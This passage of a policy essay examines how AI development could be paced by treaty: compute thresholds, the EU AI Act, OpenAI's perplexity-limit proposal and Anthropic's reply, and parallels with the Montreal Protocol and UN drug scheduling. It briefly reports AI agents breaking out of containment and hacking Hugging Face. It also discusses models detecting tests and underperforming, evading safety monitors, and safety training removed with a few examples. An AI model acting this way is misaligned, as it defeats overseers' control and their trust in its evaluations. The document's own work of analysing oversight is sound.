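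backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One proposal for an international slowdown, known as Plan A, would make discoveries about training methods public, on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If much smaller clusters are enough, publication would help the people the monitors cannot see. Another commenter concluded that a pause under such a plan couldn't last as long as its authors had hoped.

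Nesov is less pessimistic, because Anthropic said only "most" models, and its strongest ones may have needed more compute. He guesses that one of them, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With methods three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. An agency that cares only about the most capable models would therefore have large runs to look for. But this helps only for a while, since by the same calculation a developer would need a third as much compute a year later.

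The tripling may also exaggerate what a small, hidden project can do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods bring small gains at low compute and large ones at high compute. In his invented example, a technique improves efficiency fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰. Someone with a few hundred chips may not get the full benefit of methods that a leading company developed for its largest runs. The lower rows of the table are therefore more doubtful than the upper ones, but a treaty that relied on them being wrong would be risky.

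### What training compute leaves out

A company can improve a model a great deal after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. The main method is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems or behaving as its developers want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from OpenAI's figures that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. A rule can cover large reinforcement-learning runs by counting all the compute that goes into a model, but small changes with large effects are much harder to catch.

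Some of those changes are too small for a data-centre inspector to notice. Gomes cites an experiment that compromised a commercial model's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards from open models within minutes.

Developers can also spend more compute when they use a model, as OpenAI did with o3, or run thousands of copies on a single project. An agency that counted every chip would know how much capacity exists for such uses, but a limit on training runs would not cover them. According to Gomes, the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, while hardware costs fell by only about 30% a year.

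Splitting a training run across several sites makes it harder to detect, but the run still needs a large number of chips. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation, if the connections between them are fast enough. If slower connections reduce utilisation to 30%, the run takes 39 days. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. To detect a hidden run split this way, an agency would have to monitor medium-sized sites and compare their records, which is a far larger job than monitoring a few giant ones.

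Finally, chip inspections can delay the first appearance of a capability but cannot control where it spreads afterwards, because people can copy a finished model. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and a trillion of them at one byte each would take about 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Level three would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Many developers publish their weights anyway. Gomes reports that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that people could run compressed versions of such models on ordinary computers.

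### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The model's provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the threshold was just below the most advanced models and covered very few models. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, and the count will have risen since. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 29 days on 10,000 H100 chips.

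The threshold is now low compared with the largest training runs, so it covers many more models than it did at first. It has also become too high to capture a fixed level of capability, because training has become more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a model as good as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take only about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. Raising the threshold to spare less advanced models would cause the Commission to miss more of the efficient ones, while lowering it would give the Commission many more companies to supervise.

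The Commission can make either change without a new law. The Act lets it amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to take account of better algorithms or hardware. The European Parliament and the governments in the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Over six months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.7. That delay is tolerable, and far shorter than the decades the IAEA's members have spent on amending its Statute. But the Commission still has to use the procedure, and the threshold was still 10²⁵ when Gomes wrote in April 2026.

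States could avoid the repeated decisions by writing a schedule into the rule, for example by dividing the threshold by three every year. This would keep up with the assumed rate of progress, but there would soon be too many sites to monitor. After four years, an agency that began with clusters of 29,000 chips would have to look for clusters of 360, which cost about $11 million at $30,000 a chip. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford one. Lowering the threshold therefore gains an agency a few years at most, if progress stays close to the forecast rate.

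The Act also addresses the problem by combining compute with other evidence. The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the same category as those above it after looking at its test results, data and number of users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to such a model. A company with a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. Companies can then use compute as an early filter before training starts, and the Commission can use tests to decide the difficult cases later.

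This leaves a gap for models that other people modify. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who adapts a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, which usually means using more than a third of the original training compute. Training on the ten harmful examples in Gomes's case uses far less compute than that.

Waiting for evidence of harm isn't a safe substitute either, because legislators can define reportable incidents too narrowly, just as they can with compute thresholds. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

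### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed measuring the model instead of the computing that went into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, he recommends pretraining loss, which describes how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to each of N pieces of text before reading it, its loss is

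L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

and its perplexity is e to the power of L. Lower values are better. The loss falls whenever pretraining improves, whether through more chips or better algorithms, so it avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold.

On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. He suggests "common limits" that companies would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

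Comparing different companies' models is harder than comparing one company's models over time. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This lowers the loss per token and would make Anthropic's models appear closer to a limit than they are. An agency could solve this by measuring every model's loss per character on the same secret text. But its choice of text could still favour some companies. A company that trained on more computer code, for example, would do better on code.

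Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but he argued that loss misses too much to be the basis for a limit. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

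| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. A low loss is good evidence that a model is strong, but an agency looking for dangerous models needs assurance that a model is weak, which a high loss does not provide.

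A cap on perplexity, a measure of a model's loss, would leave about 52% of the pace of progress (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%), Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He examined 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year at the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group.

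If METR's time horizons slowed in the same proportion, their doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about seven, or to a little over ten at the most favourable end of the interval. That is still short of the 12 months needed by an agency that works on a yearly cycle and can cope with one doubling per cycle. Even so, halving the pace would give slow institutions twice as much time. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models, or if a cap forces everyone to concentrate on other methods. Companies under a cap would have more reason to improve their later training, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

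Kaplan's objection is partly about these incentives. If only pretraining were capped, companies might build smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which can be harder to keep safe. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. They could then move ahead quickly once the limit rose.

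They could also cheat. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to words that contain the letter, but it could be as capable as any other model. An inspector would easily catch this, but would find it much harder to trace a slightly worse score on the agency's test text to a deliberate choice.

Direct tests of capability have the same problem. Companies normally want high scores, but they would want low ones if capability were limited. A developer could submit a model before finishing its later training, or test it without the tools it would use in practice. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability without any instruction from its developer.

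Kaplan therefore proposes combining a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures. A company could still cheat on any one measure, but making all of them look low at once would be harder, especially if auditors could see how the company used the model internally.

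A trial of such access has already taken place at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The concern is reasonable, but such redactions would be a serious obstacle for an international agency. A rival government would have to accept the auditors' word without seeing what persuaded them, or learn the methods that everyone was trying to keep from spreading.

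Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the total compute a company uses to make AI more capable, instead of the size or loss of any one model. This limit would cover experiments with new algorithms and later training as well as the main run. It suits an agency that monitors hardware, because the agency could check a company's total against the number of chips the company owns.

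The difficulty is deciding which work counts as capabilities work. Companies would have a strong reason to relabel capabilities research as safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capabilities work and ignore activities that use little compute. They acknowledge that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, and that no company could evade it by relabelling. But that definition would also take compute away from safety research. Any narrower definition requires inspectors who can read the records of individual projects, because counting chips is not enough.

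## Two treaty systems that update their own lists: ozone-depleting chemicals and new drugs

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, but only for the EU. Two worldwide treaty systems have given their members similar powers for decades. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its parties can tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying anything. Under the UN drug conventions, a commission of 53 states can put a new drug under controls that apply worldwide. The drug conventions have the quicker procedure but have fallen much further behind.

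### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators and spray cans. It has 198 parties, including every UN member state. The parties can change their obligations through adjustments or amendments.

An adjustment changes the amounts or deadlines for chemicals that are already on the list. Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol* lays down most of the procedure:

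1. Expert panels assess the science and the available alternatives.
2. The secretariat sends any proposal to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority.
4. The UN Secretary-General notifies the parties. Six months later the adjustment normally binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

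At first, the states in the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the largest consumers. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, according to the text published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Neither group can therefore impose an adjustment on the other.

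In practice, the parties have always reached consensus. In 2026 they disagreed over committee seats but avoided a vote, which according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) would have been the first in the protocol's history. The voting rule may still have helped, since a state that could lose a vote has a reason to settle.

The first adjustments were agreed on 29 June 1990 and took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* gives the date for the next set, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives the date for a third.

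| Meeting | Adjustments in force | Amendment in force |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 1992 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 1994 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | – |
| Kigali, October 2016 | – | 1 January 2019 |

These adjustments took effect eight to ten months after the meeting. Including the six months' notice before the meeting, a proposal took at least 14 months to become binding.

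The original treaty required developed countries only to halve their CFC consumption by 1998. In London the parties decided that these countries should stop using CFCs by 2000, and developing countries by 2010, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*.

Three panels supply the evidence. One covers atmospheric science, one the environmental effects, and one the technology and economics, according to IISD (2024), the research institute behind the Bulletin. The technology panel works out whether an industry can manage without a chemical and what the switch would cost. In 2026, for example, the parties discussed how long aircraft will still need halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas. The panels produce a full assessment every four years, the latest for 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025), and the technology panel also reports on its progress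 every year.

### Adding a chemical

The parties must adopt an amendment, rather than an adjustment, to add a new chemical to the list, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The London Amendment added ten more CFCs and two other chemicals, and the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using to replace CFCs. Nearly every party has ratified these early amendments, but that took years.

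The Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies had adopted to replace CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the parties reached agreement on 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiations and an all-night final session.

The amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, and it had them more than a year before its start date of 1 January 2019. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Madagascar joined in August 2026, and the amendment has applied there only since 8 November, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). That is ten years after the agreement, but the delay did not hold up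 any other country. The IAEA's stalled amendment, by contrast, cannot apply to any state until two-thirds of the members have accepted it.

HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year in 2016, a rate that doubles it every five to seven years. It peaked worldwide in 2023 and fell in 2024. A faster amendment would have prevented a good deal of warming, but the treaty still covered HFCs before most of their projected growth. The Ozone Secretariat estimates that without the amendment, annual emissions would almost have tripled between 2020 and 2050.

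The Kigali Amendment also lets parties use the quick adjustment procedure to update the figures for how strongly each listed gas warms the climate, according to the text published by the Government of Canada. States ratified this change so that they would not have to ratify again each time scientists revised a figure.

Some chemicals remain outside the treaty. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed seeking more expert advice on nitrous oxide, which it called the last uncontrolled substance that depletes ozone, but then withdrew the proposal. Most human emissions of this gas come from farming, and a substitute for fertiliser would be much harder to find than a new refrigerant. Even if the parties could list nitrous oxide by adjustment, many would probably resist.

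### One new opioid, from first report to listing

States can add a drug to the UN's lists without ratifying the change. The 1961 Convention covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, the 1971 Convention covers most other drugs, and the 1988 Convention covers the chemicals used to make drugs. Each authorises the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, to update its lists.

*Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), describes how a drug is added to the treaty lists. A state or the World Health Organization (WHO) proposes the drug, and a WHO committee of independent experts reviews how addictive and harmful it is and whether it has medical uses. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs then votes. Under the 1961 Convention, the Commission can only accept or reject WHO's recommendation, by a simple majority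 of those voting. Under the 1971 Convention, it may depart from the recommendation for economic, social or legal reasons, but a listing needs the votes of 36 of its 53 members.

Isotonitazepyne (N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene), one of a family of strong synthetic opioids called nitazenes, went through this procedure recently. Laboratories first reported it in 2023 or 2024; UNODC's notices differ on the year. WHO's committee reviewed it on 20–22 October 2025, and WHO sent its recommendation to the UN Secretary-General on 27 November, according to UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026). The Commission voted at its session of 9–13 March 2026. UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) reports that the listing took effect on 29 May, the day the Secretary-General communicated it. By then 11 countries had found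 the drug, and laboratories had detected it in three people who had died.

The formal process took seven months from the expert review to the date of effect, with only about 11 weeks of that after the vote. The longer wait came before the review, while evidence accumulated. Another nitazene listed at the same session had been known since 2021. The third drug, a synthetic cannabinoid called MDMB-FUBINACA, first appeared in 2015, but few countries reported it until 2024. It was listed under the 1971 Convention, where decisions take effect after 180 days, so the controls began on 25 November 2026.

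At a UN debate in 2024, one lawyer called international listing "reactive rather than proactive", according to unofficial notes in the CND Blog's *CND Intersessional* (2024). For new synthetic drugs, the lawyer suggested exploring a faster route that both older conventions already contain. Under the 1961 Convention, the Commission can tell states to apply the strictest controls provisionally while experts are still studying a drug. The conventions contain little detail on how to do this.

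### Hundreds of new drugs and a few votes a year

UNODC counts "new psychoactive substances", which are drugs outside the 1961 and 1971 lists that may threaten public health. The count still includes those the Commission has listed since 2015. By 6 August 2026, countries had reported 1,525 of these substances, according to UNODC (2026). The Commission had listed 79 by October 2024. It added five in March 2025, according to WHO (2025), and three in March 2026. The total of 87 is about 6% of the new substances reported.

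In 2012 new substances outnumbered drugs under international control for the first time, by 251 to 234, according to UNODC's *New psychoactive substances (NPS)*. By 2025 the control lists had grown, but there were more than four times as many new substances as controlled drugs.

The raw gap makes the system look worse than it is, because many new drugs disappear without international action. UNODC's *Identified NPS* reports that 118 new drugs appeared in 2024, while 232 dropped out of the global market between 2019 and 2024. On average, a new drug lasts less than two years in a national market. The Commission can reasonably wait to see which drugs spread, as it did with MDMB-FUBINACA. But if it waits for proof that a drug is both harmful and persistent, some of the worst drugs will already have killed people.

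It is also unclear how much a listing achieves. UNODC (2021) looked at ten new drugs that the Commission listed in 2015. In most cases fewer countries reported the drug afterwards, but the decline had often begun before the decision. National bans, publicity and the arrival of replacements may have contributed. An American delegate asked in the 2024 debate whether listing now works mainly as a signal to criminals to stop using a substance, since many newly listed drugs have no legal trade to regulate.

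### How variants get around a list

Drug makers can avoid controls by slightly changing a listed molecule. N-desethyl etonitazene, a nitazene known since 2021, is the older opioid etonitazene with one small group of atoms removed. Under a list that names individual molecules, it counts as a different drug.

If a molecule has k places where a chemist can attach any of m different groups of atoms, the number of possible versions is

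N = mᵏ

With four places and five options for each, there are 5⁴ = 625 versions. Most may be useless as drugs, but a chemist who finds 20 that work has 20 products, and the experts have to collect evidence on each one separately.

In 2015, 52 of 56 countries reviewed had responded to new drugs by adding them to their national lists one at a time, according to UNODC's *Different approaches to a multi-faceted problem*. Some countries with many new drugs have since controlled whole families of them. A "generic" law describes a core chemical structure and which changes to it are covered, so one decision could ban all 625 versions, including those nobody has made yet. An "analogue" law is even broader and bans anything chemically similar to a listed drug, but a court may have to decide whether a drug is similar enough. Both kinds of law can also cover harmless molecules that medical researchers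 want to study.

China controlled nitazenes as a family in July 2025. UNODC (2026) reports that laboratories then began to find more orphines, another family of synthetic opioids with a different core structure. It considers the pattern consistent with drug makers switching products in response. China's decision can't be the whole explanation, though, because one orphine, cychlorphine, had been spreading since 2024, mainly in North America. Cychlorphine is stronger than fentanyl, and laboratories have found it in 78 people who died. British government advisers now want to control orphines as a family too.

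Family control therefore delays traffickers for longer than an individual listing does. Traffickers who could previously avoid control by altering one part of a molecule now need a different core structure, which takes more chemical skill but is clearly possible. The Commission has begun to do something similar internationally, listing two series of closely related precursors, 16 substances in all. According to the UN Information Service, the UN's narcotics board called these decisions the first of their kind.

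### How much the rules explain

| | Ozone adjustment | Ozone amendment | Drug listing, 1961 | Drug listing, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Limits on listed chemicals | Usually the list itself | The list itself | The list itself |
| Who has to agree | All parties by consensus, or two-thirds with a majority in both groups | The parties' meeting, then each state | A simple majority of Commission members voting | 36 of 53 Commission members |
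| When it takes effect | 6 months after notice | After enough ratifications | On receipt of notice | 180 days after notice |

The drug conventions have faster and more flexible rules for updating their lists. Yet the parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026, while drug makers bring out new products much faster than the Commission lists them. Under the ozone treaty's rules, the Commission would need an amendment for every new drug and would fall even further behind. Under the drug conventions' rules, the ozone treaty's parties could have added HFCs by a vote and perhaps saved several years. But China, India and the Gulf states would probably not have accepted being outvoted on something as costly as air conditioning, so the talks might still have been long.

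The speed of growth doesn't explain the difference either. The cumulative number of new drugs reported rose by about 14% a year between 2012 and 2026, roughly the rate at which HFC consumption was growing in 2016. But the drug figure counts different products, and each new one usually needs its own evidence, recommendation and vote, whereas a single limit on HFCs applies however many tonnes of gas companies want to make.

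The number and kind of producers probably mattered more than the rules. A fairly small group of chemical companies, led by DuPont, made most of the world's CFCs. They operated legally from large plants and could earn money by selling the replacements. The makers of synthetic drugs, by contrast, are often criminals already. Synthetic drugs can be made anywhere without growing crops, according to a warning from the UN's narcotics board reported in Global Issues' *‘Rapid expansion’ of synthetic drugs reshaping illicit markets, UN anti-narcotics body warns* (2025).

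Substitutes helped the ozone treaty but made drug control harder. A refrigerator can work well with a different gas, and the parties to the ozone treaty have provided $695 million for 2027–2029 to help developing countries make such changes. A drug trafficker's natural substitute for a banned opioid is another dangerous opioid. The ozone treaty had a mild version of this problem when industry moved from CFCs to HCFCs and then to HFCs. But each change took years because new refrigerants need new factories and equipment, so the parties had time to amend the treaty.

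The ozone treaty has not fully succeeded. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, one of the strongest greenhouse gases under the treaty, do not match the emissions that states report. In November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged states to share data voluntarily, but could not agree on further measures against illegal trade. Even under a well-designed treaty, a few factories that hide their emissions can cause problems.

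### Chips are more like CFCs, modified models more like drugs

The advanced chip industry is even more concentrated than the CFC industry was. A treaty could set a performance threshold for controlled chips and let states adjust it without ratification. Chip companies can produce variants too. After the United States restricted exports of its fastest AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed versions with slower connections between chips to stay within the rules, and the US government took a year to close the loophole. But a new chip needs expensive design work and time in one of a few factories, so regulators would face a handful of variants a year instead of dozens.

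Countries could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators, but advanced chips have no cheap substitute, so a country that gave them up would have much less AI. States are therefore more likely to accept a treaty that requires counting chips and monitoring large sites than one that phases out advanced chips. Money for poorer countries helped the ozone treaty, but it would not make up for what the United States or China would lose by giving up these chips.

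Even adjustments would be slow for AI if they took 14 months, as they do under the Montreal Protocol. In that time, HFC consumption would rise by 12 to 18% at its 2016 growth rate. The computing power of Nvidia's chips, which doubles every ten months, would grow 2.6-fold, and METR's time horizons would grow about 15-fold at their current pace. The six months' notice before a new limit takes effect would also cause a problem that did not arise with refrigerants, because a developer with 100,000 H100 chips could complete several training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, at 29 days each, before the lower limit applied.

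An AI treaty would need something closer to the drug conventions' provisional control. A technical committee could order a temporary limit at once, and member states could confirm or cancel it within a few months. This would give the committee considerable power, so governments would probably insist on narrow grounds for using it. If they agreed to those grounds in the original treaty, they would not have to negotiate them during an emergency.

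Modified AI models are much more like new drugs than ozone-depleting chemicals, because anyone with a model's weights can make a variant cheaply. If a treaty banned specific dangerous models and identified each file by a digital fingerprint, changing a single number in the file would produce a new fingerprint that was not on the list. A family rule would work better because it could cover the banned model and everything derived from it, so regulators would not have to list each version.

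Such a rule would not cover a different model with the same dangerous ability, much as the controls on nitazenes did not cover the orphines. States could instead ban any model that scores above a set level on a test of a dangerous ability, such as designing biological weapons. That would cover models of every origin, but somebody would have to test each suspicious one. The joint test by South Korea and Singapore showed how far two competent laboratories' results can differ on the same model.

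The drug conventions also control ingredients, which is a way to avoid having to list every new variant of a drug. In AI the main ingredient is a strong base model, and far fewer companies can train one than can modify one. A treaty could make those companies test a model for dangerous abilities before they publish its weights, because adding the model to a list afterwards would not recall the copies. Drug makers responded to controls on ingredients by designing new ingredients. In AI, the equivalent would be a cheaper way to train a base model. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, many more developers will be able to train such a model within a few years.
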